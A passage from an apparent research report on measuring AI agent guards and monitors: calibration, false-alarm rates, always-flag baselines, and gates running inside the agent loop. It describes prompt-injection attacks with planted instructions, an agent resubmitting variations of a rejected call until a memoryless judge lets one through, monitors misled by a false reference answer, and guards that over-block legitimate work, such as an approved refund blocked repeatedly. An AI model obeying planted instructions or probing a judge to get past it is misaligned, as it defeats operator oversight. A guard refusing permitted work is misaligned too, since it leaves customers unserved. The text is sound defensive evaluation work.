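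An operator who worries more about false alarms can calibrate on authorized cases instead. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for phishing detection, using only legitimate messages to limit how often the system acts on a legitimate message. Legitimate cases are much easier to collect than violations. But this guarantee doesn't limit misses, so a system that never acts satisfies it. An operator who wants to limit both errors has to check the threshold on both classes, and a weak judge may have no threshold that meets both limits.

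### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

Ray's largest calibration study used the AgentDojo test described earlier, treating 97 user requests as authorized actions and 35 attacker goals as violations. The 23 judges had AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.858. Ray split the data in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

With a 5% target miss rate, every judge's threshold blocked everything. According to Ray's appendix, this happened because half the data contains too few violations. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and the target requires 19. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything, so this result is not evidence about the quality of the 23 judges.

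The 10% target is more informative. With 17 or 18 violations, the method sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. At this setting, the Gemma-2-9B judge blocked 78.0% of authorized requests and missed 1.0% of violations, as reported earlier. A judge that never repeats a score would have an expected miss rate between 5% and 6% at this threshold. Gemma's much lower rate suggests that several of the 35 violations share its lowest score, so the gate usually catches either all of those tied violations or none.

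Some of Gemma's false blocks come from the small sample and some from its weak scores. Under the normal model, a judge with Gemma's AUROC would still block about 51% of authorized requests even if the operator had an unlimited sample of violations and could set the miss rate at exactly 10%. More data would therefore help considerably, but the gate would still be poor.

Ray also checked whether the data confirmed that the gates met their targets. For Gemma with a 20% target, the observed miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so Ray doesn't count the target as confirmed. Testing 23 judges at four targets gave 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them, all but one at the 5% target. In 26 others the upper bound was within the target, and in the remaining 42 only the observed rate was.

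The same shortage of data makes it hard to rank the judges. None was significantly better than Gemma after Ray corrected for the number of comparisons, but the study could typically detect only AUROC differences of about 0.10 or more. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

The judges in this study received only short instructions, with no tool call, arguments or record of what the agent had done, so Gemma's 78% doesn't estimate how often it would block real calls in context. More context might help a lot, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter judge in Ray's matched test of instruction sources.

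### How much a perfect score on a few violations proves

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. If many operators each calibrate a gate on 19 violations with a 5% target, their gates' miss rates will average 5%, assuming the scores have no ties. But about 38% of the operators will have gates that miss more than 5% of violations, and about 14% will have gates that miss more than 10%. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that their own gate meets the 5% target needs 59 violations, and the gate must catch all of them.

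*Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses this stricter standard for gates that stop agent episodes likely to fail. Its gates must let a set share of successful episodes continue, with 95% confidence for each gate. When there are too few successful episodes to support that guarantee, the gate stops nothing. This is the opposite of block-all, because the guarantee limits how often the gate stops episodes that would have succeeded.

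The same caution applies when an evaluator tests a fixed gate and finds perfect recall. The exact binomial bound used earlier for allowed calls works for recall too. In its two-sided 95% form, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower limit p for 20 of 20 solves p^20 = 0.025:

p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

A gate that catches 20 of 20 could therefore have a true recall of about 83%, the same as a gate that flags 83% of calls at random. Larger samples raise this lower limit on recall slowly.

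| Violations caught | Lower limit for true recall |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 35 of 35 | 90% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% |
| 368 of 368 | 99% |

Many evaluations calculate confidence intervals with a formula based on the normal approximation, which breaks down here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width at a perfect score, as if 20 successes had proved 100% recall. It is also too narrow at other scores. In their simulations with 100 test items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one to Clopper–Pearson, which tends to be too wide. For 20 of 20, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have a lower limit of about 84%, so the choice between them matters little here.

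All these intervals assume that the violations are independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals are unreliable when they ignore clusters of related test items.

### When new violations differ from the old ones

A guaranteed miss rate may not hold, however large the sample, if future violations differ from the ones in it. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 15% of violations in the labeled tool calls but 46% on AgentDojo. Its false-block rate barely changed, from 9% to 10%, so an operator monitoring only that rate would not have noticed the increase in misses.

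The 54% is 19 of 35 violations, with a Wilson interval from 38% to 70%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the first set was also small, but 85% is well outside that interval.

Calibrated thresholds sometimes still work in a new setting. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated gates for tool calls on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and tested them on the fourth, with an error budget of 2%. Gates with separately calibrated thresholds for different fields of a call stayed within budget in all 24 combinations of model and task group, while gates calibrated only on the total error stayed within budget in 12. In another test, a frozen threshold exceeded its budget after the data shifted, with an average error rate of 4.8% and a worst case of 60%. Recalibrating on the new data reduced the rate to 0.06% or less.

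Changing the judge, including its prompt, also voids the guarantee, because the scoring rule has to be fixed before calibration. When Ray reworded the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's AUROC on the labeled tool calls fell from 0.96 to 0.83, so a threshold chosen under the old wording could have a very different miss rate under the new one. If only the prompt changes, the operator can rescore the old violations. If the violations themselves change, the operator needs a new sample, with at least 19 cases for a 5% target.

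## Tests on stored cases: guards and monitors that flag almost everything

The clearest case of near-universal flagging comes from a test on written reasoning rather than actions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Three frontier models wrote the solutions, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, and two models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 107 solutions contain a false step and 130 do not.

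When the monitors had no reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions. It caught about 104 of the 107 flawed ones but also flagged about 120 of the 130 sound ones. Its precision was about 46%, compared with 45% for flagging every solution. The F1 scores and Youden's J in the table are derived from the published rates.

| Monitor | Flag rate | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Youden's J |
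|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-flag | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 45.7% | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 16.3% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
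| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 10.1% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 26.4% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Yeadon and colleagues point out that DeepSeek ranks first among the eight monitors on recall. It still ranks third on F1, but last on Youden's J. A rule that always flags would beat five of the eight monitors on F1.

A higher threshold would probably not help. Each monitor also output a confidence score for whether a solution contained an error, and DeepSeek's scores had an AUROC of 0.473. With this many cases, a scorer with no signal would get between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of samples, so 0.473 is consistent with chance and doesn't show that DeepSeek tends to score correct solutions higher than flawed ones. The 13 solutions that DeepSeek passed are only weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. Three of them were flawed, and a monitor that passed 13 solutions at random would pass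 three or fewer flawed ones about 9% of the time.

Qwen3-32B is almost as uninformative, with a J of 0.06, but it would alarm fewer people because it flags only 65% of the solutions.

### Working out a false-positive rate that a paper leaves out

Papers on guards for agents often report accuracy, recall and F1 without a false-positive rate. Those three numbers are enough to recover it. Let A be accuracy, R recall, and t the share of all cases that are true positives. F1 is 2t divided by 2t plus the share of errors, which is 1 − A, so

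t = F1·(1 − A) / (2·(1 − F1)).

The base rate b is then t/R. Misses make up b·(1 − R) of all cases, and the remaining errors are false alarms:

false-positive rate = (1 − A − b·(1 − R)) / (1 − b).

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guards to classify an agent's trajectory (the full record of its messages, tool calls and their results) as safe or unsafe. One of their comparison models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model. On ASSE-Safety, a set of labeled agent records, it had 98.3% recall, 55.2% accuracy and an F1 of 0.706. From these figures, the formulas give a base rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of about 97%. The calculation gives the same base rate for the guard that Feng and colleagues trained, which helps check the method.

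Llama behaved in the same way on two other test sets.

| Test set | Share unsafe | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 for always-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 53% | 100% | 98% | 0.695 | 0.691 |
| ASSE-Safety | 55% | 98.3% | 97% | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| ATBench-500 | 50% | 99.2% | 100% | 0.663 | 0.667 |

Llama's result on ATBench-500 is slightly worse than flagging everything. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, where Llama flagged all but two, both unsafe.

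Feng and colleagues note that a model can reach very high recall by over-predicting the unsafe label, and they point to Llama's low accuracy. F1 doesn't reveal this over-prediction. On ASSE-Safety, their own guard had a lower F1 (0.682) than Llama, although it flagged 64% of unsafe records and only about 28% of safe ones. Its J is about 0.36, compared with 0.01 for Llama.

On R-Judge, however, the trained guard comes much closer to flagging everything. It had 91% recall, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 80% of the safe records. Its F1 of 0.697 is less than 0.01 above what a guard would score by flagging every record. Feng and colleagues describe this result as a substantially better balance of precision and recall than existing guards achieve. That is true of the two other guards in the comparison, but they were easy to beat because they missed most unsafe records.

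### When always flagging would top the table

The main result of *BraveGuard* is that three trained guards averaged 82.4% accuracy on AgentHazard-Strongest, while seven existing guards averaged 38.8%. The benchmark is a set of tasks that lead computer-use agents into harmful behavior, and the guards classified trajectories from an agent running on GPT-5.5. The published rates are consistent with 263 trajectories, 195 of them unsafe. With those counts, a rule that flagged every trajectory would have been 74% accurate.

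The trained guards do beat that rule, and they also discriminate between safe and unsafe trajectories. The one built on Llama Guard flagged 181 of the 195 unsafe trajectories and 32 of the 68 safe ones. But a rule could get most of the improvement from 38.8% to 82.4% just by flagging more, because the existing guards' errors came mostly from flagging too little.

Feng and colleagues ran the same tasks with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which behaved unsafely in 244 of 263 trajectories. A rule that flags every trajectory would have an accuracy of 92.8% and an F1 of 0.963 on this set. The best of the trained guards reached 90.9% and 0.949. No guard or judge in the comparison beat the rule on either measure.

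The best guard is still useful, because it flagged 225 of the 244 unsafe trajectories and only 5 of the 19 safe ones. With 19 safe cases, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 49%. The test set's accuracy figures reward indiscriminate flagging, and it has too few safe cases to accurately measure the false-positive rate, which would reveal such flagging.

The external test in *AgentPolicyForge* has the same weakness. Its trained guard checked tool calls from 114 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in VIOLA, a benchmark of policy violations. Only 18 of the runs were benign. The guard's F1 was 0.84 and its accuracy 74%, but blocking every run would have scored 0.91 and 84%. The guard stopped 78 of the 96 runs with violations and interfered with 12 of the 18 benign ones. With so few benign runs, the resulting J of 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero.

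The paper reports J alongside F1, which makes the problem easy to find. It attributes the false alarms partly to run length, since the average run contains about 15 calls and a single false alarm counts the whole run as blocked.

### Guards that react to an attack in the record

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested guards on individual tool calls instead of whole runs. Each guard received the user's request, the history so far and the next proposed call. The researchers took the calls from agents running on existing safety benchmarks and labeled each one safe, controversial or unsafe. Their strict scoring counts controversial calls as unsafe.

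The next table covers two of their three test sets. In the AgentHarm calls, the user usually asks for something harmful. In the AgentDojo calls, the user's task is legitimate, but someone has planted instructions in the data. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores and class counts.

| Guard | AgentHarm: recall | AgentHarm: false-positive rate | AgentDojo: recall | AgentDojo: false-positive rate |
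|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 88% | 99% | 79% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96% | 91% | 97% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent-THU flagged 188 of the 206 safe calls. Its F1 was 0.826, slightly below the 0.836 it would have scored by flagging every call, since 525 of the 731 calls count as unsafe. Qwen2.5-7B had a J of only 0.02 on the same calls. Even TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained themselves, flagged nearly half of the safe calls.

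Counting controversial calls as unsafe makes a rule that flags every call look much better. If they counted as safe, the share of AgentHarm calls labeled unsafe would fall from 72% to 29%, and the rule's F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.45.

On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls but also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. The unsafe calls in AgentDojo use ordinary tools with bad arguments, such as a payment to an attacker's account. Mou and colleagues attribute false alarms like GPT-4o's to the attack text in the history. The agent may read this text, ignore it, and go on with the user's task, but a guard that reacts to its presence will flag the legitimate calls too.

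This explanation fits the results, but the test doesn't isolate it. Safe and unsafe calls can differ in many ways besides their arguments. GPT-4o also correctly allowed 38% of the safe calls, so it was responding to something more than the presence of an attack.

### A strict judge that still discriminates

A judge can achieve high recall without flagging nearly everything. For operators who can't accept a missed violation, Caldwell and colleagues recommend using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, given the general policy, the user's request and the proposed call. In *ScopeJudge*, this judge caught 94% of violations while flagging 19% of all calls. Its precision was 0.39 and 7.7% of calls were violations, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%.

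F1 is more informative here than in the tests above because violations are rare, so rejecting every call would score only 0.14. Opus scored 0.55 at this setting, and the best judge, GLM-5.2 with the full record, scored 0.66. Caldwell and colleagues also scored each of their five human experts against the majority of the other four. The experts averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best judge was within the human range.

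Opus caught about 26 more of the roughly 377 violations than the cheaper GLM-5.2 setting recommended for cost-sensitive use, but it also raised about 240 more false alarms. That is about nine more false alarms for each additional violation caught, so Opus is the better choice if missing a violation does more harm than about nine false alarms, leaving aside the price of running the judge.

A stored set also lets researchers rerun judges on the same calls with different information. When Caldwell and colleagues showed the judges the agent's earlier tool calls as well as the user's request, GLM-5.2's recall rose from 79% to 87% and its flag rate fell slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more permissive. Its false-positive rate fell from about 9% to 2.5%, but its recall fell from 81% to 43%, which lowered its J (recall minus false-positive rate) from 0.72 to 0.40. Each setting ran only once,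 so small differences between judges may be noise, but a 38-point loss of recall is unlikely to be.

### Better judgment or a lower threshold

A guard can appear to improve when it has only become more likely to block. *AgentPolicyForge* provides the data to check this, because its guard grades each call from 0 (pass) to 4 (block) and the researchers scored the saved grades under two rules. For the untrained guard, blocking at level 2 or higher instead of only at level 4 prevented most of the successful attacks but blocked about four times as many benign episodes.

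On a second test set, drawn from groups of scenarios absent from the training data, the stricter rule reduced successful attacks from 17.11% to 4.61% but raised over-blocking from 1.97% to 18.42%. J rose slightly under the stricter rule on the first set and fell slightly on the second. The stricter rule used the same grades, so the guard's ability to tell the two kinds of episode apart had hardly changed.

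On the first set, which has 535 episodes with violations and 535 benign ones, ten rounds of training changed the guard's results as follows.

| Guard | Blocks at | Successful attacks | Benign episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Level 4 | 105 | 19 |
| Trained | Level 4 | 44 | 40 |
| Untrained | Level 2 and above | 17 | 78 |
| Trained | Level 2 and above | 16 | 67 |

At level 4, training seems to stop 61 more attacks. Under the stricter rule, it stops one more attack and blocks 11 fewer benign episodes, so *AgentPolicyForge* correctly concludes that a stricter rule does not fully replace training. But much of the gain at level 4 came from calls that the guard already suspected and rated level 2, which training moved to level 4.

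One refinement of the training is an even clearer case. The researchers compared guards trained on requests from a fixed collection of attack strategies with guards trained while the collection grew. At level 4, the growing collection cut successful attacks from 10.84% to 8.22%. When level 2 also counted as a block, the fixed collection led to one fewer successful attack and the same number of benign blocks. Of the 15 attacks that only the guard trained on the growing collection stopped at level 4, 13 had moved up from level 2. The paper reports this and limits its claim accordingly, but the level-4 results alone would have made the change look like better detection.

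### The opposite failure

Some guards fail by flagging almost nothing, and precision makes them look better than they are. On AgentHazard trajectories from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.53%. Its recall, accuracy and F1 are consistent with it flagging only one of the 263 trajectories, which was one of the 187 unsafe ones. Because that flag was correct, precision was 100%.

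When most cases are safe, accuracy favors guards that flag almost nothing. Of the AgentDojo calls that Mou and colleagues tested, 71% are safe. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 6 of the 352 unsafe calls and 13 of the 868 safe ones, for an accuracy of 70.6% and a J of 0.002. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call, with an accuracy of only 55.7% but a J of 0.38. An operator choosing between them by accuracy would deploy Qwen3Guard, which missed almost every unsafe call.

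The same guard was more useful on AgentHarm, where it had 85% recall and a 31% false-positive rate. Developers trained Qwen3Guard to moderate the text of prompts and answers, so it can recognize a harmful request from the wording, but a call to an ordinary payment tool with the wrong account number looks harmless. The same model at the same threshold can therefore miss almost every violation of one kind and flag heavily on another.

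### Matched cases show what a gate responds to

Error rates show whether a gate separates violations from authorized actions, but not which feature of the record it uses. To find out, the evaluator can create matched cases by changing a single feature of one case, then compare the gate's decisions on the two versions. If the change turns an authorized action into a violation, the gate should allow the original and flag the changed version.

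Indiscriminate rules do badly on pairs of this kind. Always-block gets none right, because it gives both versions the same answer. A rule that flags each version independently with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25% and falls to about 2% at a 98% flag rate. Scores on these pairs also don't depend on the base rate of violations, since every pair contains one violation and one authorized action.

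The two versions in each of Ray's 123 pairs, described earlier, differ only in the source of the instruction. Concordance is the share of pairs in which the unauthorized version scores higher, with ties counting half. It was 0.500 for the 0.5-billion-parameter judge, 0.561 for the 3-billion one and 0.967 for the 7-billion one. Because the 3-billion judge tied on most pairs, a gate built on it would give both versions the same decision in at least 108 of the 123 pairs at any threshold. That judge's AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary tool calls evidently didn't depend much on the source of the instruction.

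*Influence Is Not Authority* reports that a guard called AttriGuard blocked 87 of 240 unauthorized actions (36%) and 113 of 240 authorized ones (47%), for a J of −0.11. Recall alone would not have shown that the guard blocked authorized actions more often than unauthorized ones. Thresholds that avoided flagging any benign action missed between 62.5% and 75.0% of the unauthorized ones.

Evaluators can also build the test around a misleading cue. NotInject, which Li and Liu published with *InjecGuard* in 2024, contains benign prompts with words that are common in attacks, so a detector that reacts to those words will flag the prompts. Because the set contains no attacks, a detector that allows everything gets a perfect score, and evaluators need a second set to measure recall.

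For agents, the equivalent of a suspicious word is often a planted instruction that the agent has read. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels trajectories by what the agent tries to do after reading the instruction. If an agent reads an instruction to leak credentials and refuses, the trajectory is safe. If it calls a tool to send them, the trajectory is unsafe even if the call fails. A test set with many trajectories of both kinds penalizes guards that flag whenever an attack is present. In *AgentPolicyForge*, every violation uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't succeed by memorizing a list of forbidden tools and has to check the arguments, the resources or the circumstances.

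### A change that should make no difference

Another kind of matched test changes a feature that doesn't affect the correct decision, so the gate's decision should stay the same. Yeadon and colleagues ran such a test on seven of their eight monitors. They kept each physics solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt presented as correct.

In the first version, monitors reviewed 82 solutions that each contained a false step and ended in a wrong answer, and were told that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was on average 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no reference answer. Strong monitors were affected too. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of these solutions with no reference answer and 27% with the false one, while Claude Fable 5 went from 83% to 19%.

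Monitors given the false answer even passed solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a reference answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. The monitor passed 2 of those solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

The second version used 50 sound solutions and presented a wrong answer as correct. The flag rate rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a specific step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the solution was labeled error-free. Many gates return a reason with each refusal, and these results suggest that a specific reason should not be treated as evidence that the refusal was right.

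DeepSeek V4 Flash was the exception in the first version. It kept flagging nearly everything when the prompt endorsed the wrong answer, so on that test alone it would look like the most robust monitor of the seven. Any rule that ignores its input passes every test in which the right decision stays the same, so these tests are informative only for a gate that has already shown it can change its decision on pairs where the right decision changes.

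Yeadon and colleagues add that relying on the supplied answer is not necessarily irrational, since a reliable answer is evidence about whether a solution contains an error. But it makes evaluation harder, because a rule that only compared final answers with the true ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the full set, higher than any monitor achieved without a reference answer. That rule would catch none of the 24 solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

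The same danger arises for an action gate when the test record reveals the label through information the deployed gate won't have. Mean balanced accuracy across the eight monitors rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when they received the true answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, where the true answer doesn't reveal the label, it rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

### What a stored record leaves out

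The share of violations in these test sets depends on how researchers built them, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent in real use tries something it shouldn't. The share is 7.7% in *ScopeJudge*, 29% in the AgentDojo calls, 55% in ASSE-Safety and 93% in the AgentHazard trajectories from the Gemini agent. Caldwell and colleagues chose to keep the rate at which violations occurred in their runs, but they had designed the tasks to tempt agents.

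GPT-4o's precision on the AgentDojo calls was 39%. If violations made up 1% of traffic, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 1.6%. The false-positive rate may also differ in other traffic, because the safe calls in that set come from a benchmark full of planted instructions. Ordinary calls with no attack nearby might cause far fewer false alarms.

Filtering can bias the results in the other direction. *AgentPolicyForge* started with 1,620 candidate episodes for its first test set and kept the 1,183 that an automatic checker could decide with certainty. Human review and balancing reduced these to 1,070. The filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but a deployed guard would also have to decide the ambiguous episodes that the filter removed.

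A larger gap is that stored cases don't show how the agent would respond to a block. In *ScopeJudge*, a judge that rejects the tenth call of a run still judges the eleventh, which the agent proposed after the tenth had gone through. If the tenth call had actually been blocked, the agent might instead have retried it or proposed a safer alternative.

Caldwell and colleagues note that when a judge has no memory of earlier calls, an agent can easily submit variations of a rejected call until one gets through. Opus's high-recall setting has no such memory and misses about 6% of violations. If an agent tried ten variations of a forbidden call and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 45% of the time. But the variations might all fail for the same reason, or the agent might give up after the first refusal. The agent never received a refusal from the judge in the stored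 runs, so they contain no evidence of how it would respond to one.

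## What heavy blocking does when the gate runs inside the agent's loop

An agent whose call is blocked may retry it, try another route or give up, so each block changes which calls reach the gate next. Error rates measured on stored calls therefore don't determine how many violations get through or how much work the agent finishes.

### Identical records, different costs

Ray's two systems from the first section show how much the consequences of blocking can differ, even between systems that have the same ROC curve and behave identically without a gate. In each system, the agent proposes two calls, and the judge gives every call the same score. The first call is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second call is always authorized. If the gate blocks it, the second call is authorized in system A but is a violation with probability p in system B.

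Suppose the operator accepts no violations at all. Since the scores contain no information, the gate has to block the first call in both systems. It can then allow the second call in A but not in B. The expected number of authorized calls that it blocks is

system A: 1 − q

system B: (1 − q) + (1 − p).

If q is 10% and p is 20%, the cost is 0.9 authorized calls per episode in A and 1.7 in B.

### A retry with a lower score

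Ray's second model shows how a stored test can overstate a gate's safety. In this model, the agent's first call scores high 40% of the time and low otherwise. Of these first calls, 80% of the high-scoring ones and 20% of the low-scoring ones are violations. The episode ends when the gate allows a call. If the gate blocks the first call, the agent proposes one more, which always scores low. That second call is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, and 2% if the first scored low.

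In another example, the gate blocks only high-scoring calls. Without the gate, 44% of episodes contain a violation. Testing the gate on calls stored from those runs would give a predicted rate of 12%. When the gate runs in the loop, the rate is 36%, because many blocked agents try again with a low-scoring violation that the gate allows.

| Rule | Episodes with a violation | Authorized calls blocked per episode |
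|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0 |
| Block high scores, predicted from stored calls | 12% | 0.08 |
| Block high scores, in the loop | 36% | 0.08 |
| Block everything | 0% | 1.31 |
| Best fixed threshold with at most 5% unsafe episodes | 5% | 1.14 |
| Best rule with memory and at most 5% unsafe episodes | 5% | 0.55 |

A fixed threshold can meet the 5% limit only by blocking everything in about 86% of episodes, chosen at random, even though the first scores are informative. A gate that stores its earlier decisions can block the retry that follows a high score and allow the one that follows a blocked low score, which halves the loss from blocking.

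Ray also derives a general rule for when to block. In the notation used earlier for the Bayes threshold, where p is the probability of a violation, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false block, the gate should block when

p·c_FN − (1 − p)·c_FP ≥ Γ.

Here Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the episode after a block, minus the expected loss after an allow. If Γ is zero, this reduces to the Bayes threshold. With a loss of 1 for a false block and 99 for a miss, that threshold is 1%. If each block also leads to retries and further errors that add a loss of 9 on average, it rises to 10%. Γ can also be negative, for instance if a block usually makes the agent correct a mistake.

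### 949 episodes with and without a gate

Ray then measured the effect on a real agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent ran 949 AgentDojo episodes three times, with no gate, a heavy gate and a light gate. Each episode combined a user's task with a planted instruction. The heavy gate used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a threshold of 50 out of 100, and the light gate used the 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 70.

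| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 241 (25.4%) |
| Light | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 231 (24.3%) |
| Heavy | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 171 (18.0%) |

With the heavy gate, 41 fewer attacks succeeded and 70 fewer tasks were completed. The light gate's smaller reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant after Ray adjusted for differences between the four groups of tasks (p = 0.09).

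Of the 70 tasks lost to the heavy gate, 57 were in the 560 workspace episodes, where it added no safety because no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate still blocked 85% of the calls there. Only 13 of the lost tasks were in the banking, Slack and travel groups, where all the successful attacks occurred. An operator who knew this could have used the gate on those three groups alone.

More blocking doesn't reliably reduce successful attacks, either. Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge from the 23-judge static study, as a gate on the banking tasks. At its strictest setting it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Task success fell from 41% to 33%.

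### Could random blocking have done as well?

Ray doesn't report results for a gate that blocks 78% of calls at random, so the fall in attacks can't be credited solely to the gate's ability to tell harmful calls from harmless ones. A rough calculation suggests that random blocking might have stopped about as many attacks, because an attack in AgentDojo needs at least two calls to go through, one that reads the planted text and one that carries out its instruction.

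The heavy gate blocked 60% of calls in the Slack group. A random gate with the same block rate would let through both calls an attack needs 16% of the time, so 4 of the 25 attacks would succeed. By the same calculation, about 1 of 8 would succeed in the travel group, where the heavy gate blocked 62% of calls, and almost none of 12 in banking, where it blocked 91%. The total is about 5 successful attacks, compared with 4 under the heavy gate. This assumes that the agent never retries. Retries would get more attacks past a random gate, while attacks that need three or more calls would succeed less often.

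The judge may, however, have allowed many of the calls that the tasks needed. The agent completed 171 tasks under the heavy gate, whereas random blocking at the same rates would leave about 42 if every task needs at least one call and the agent never retries. There could be other explanations. For example, if the agent kept resubmitting a few refused calls, the repeats would raise the share of blocked calls without affecting the rest of its work. Something like this may have happened in banking, where the agent completed 54 tasks with 91% of its calls blocked and 55 with no gate.

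Labels on individual calls would help distinguish between these explanations, but AgentDojo only checks whether an attack succeeded in the whole episode. Ray chose not to label every call with the episode's result, because even a successful attack includes ordinary calls.

A random gate would be a better test. It should match the heavy gate's flag rate within each group of tasks and give the same decision whenever the agent repeats a call. If it made a new random decision each time with a 78% chance of blocking, an agent could get a call through within five attempts about 71% of the time, whereas a judge that scores the call the same way each time would keep blocking it. Evaluators should repeat the random run several times with new draws. The judge improves on random blocking if its gate lets fewer attacks through without reducing the number of tasks the agent completes, or if the agent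 completes more tasks without more attacks getting through. An always-block run would also be useful because it shows how many tasks count as complete when no tool call goes through.

### Attacks that occurred only with the gate

Ray reran the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and recorded each one's outcome with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 38 episodes without a gate and in 9 with the heavy gate. In 34 episodes the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. If the gate made no difference, these 39 episodes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely (p = 0.0000024). For the light gate the split was 29 to 22, which is consistent with no effect.

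Ray takes the attacks that occurred only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's path and sometimes leads to a different attack. That is plausible, but outcomes also varied between runs of the same condition, even though both models ran at temperature 0 to limit random variation. The same 389 episodes had 45 successful attacks without a gate in the first run and 38 in the second. With the heavy gate, they had 4 in the first run and 9 in the second. At least 7 ungated episodes and at least 5 gated ones therefore changed outcome between runs for reasons unrelated to the gate.

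The travel group in the first set of reruns is an accidental control, because the light gate never blocked a call there. Yet 9 attacks succeeded with the gate and 8 without it, so at least one succeeded "only with the gate" although the gate did nothing. Random variation could explain the 5 attacks that succeeded only with the gate across the reruns, but it can't easily explain the split of 34 to 5, because it should change outcomes in both directions. To measure this variation, an evaluator would run the ungated agent twice and count how many attacks succeed in only one run.

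### Recovering from a block or giving up

*TACT-Bench* looked more closely at what agents do after a block. The agents serve customers of a simulated shop under a written policy, and in some episodes the customer tries to talk them into breaking it. The researchers tested six models as the agent, with two guards on calls that change something, such as issuing a refund. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the call and the shop's records. Policy-Guard, the checklist-based guard from the first section, is a language model that also reads the conversation. Both explain each block and suggest a next step.

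| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,541 | 1,948 |
| Calls blocked | 109 (7.1%) | 627 (32.2%) |
| Benign episodes with a block | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
| Benign episodes with a false block never reversed | 0 | 101 (8.1%) |
| Episodes with a block that still reached a safe end | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Agents proposed 26% more calls under Policy-Guard on the same tasks, which is consistent with blocked agents retrying. Retrying rarely helped when the block was wrong, since 100 of the 101 episodes in the fourth row failed.

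In one benign case, the shop had already approved a refund for a customer who would keep the item. The agent checked the approval, confirmed the details with the customer and proposed the refund. Policy-Guard recognized the approval but blocked the call for lack of separate proof of a claim review. Under the shop's policy, the approval itself records a completed review, so the agent had done what the policy required and had no mistake to correct. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times, even after the agent had also read the order details, and the agent finally handed the customer to a person.

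When a guard correctly blocks an action, the agent can fix its mistake. On average, agents completed 92.7% of benign tasks without a guard, 95.6% with Tool-Guard and 85.9% with Policy-Guard. Tool-Guard's blocks probably raised the completion rate by steering agents away from wrong actions. Without a guard, three of the six models used a forbidden tool in 4% to 7% of benign episodes, and with Tool-Guard none did.

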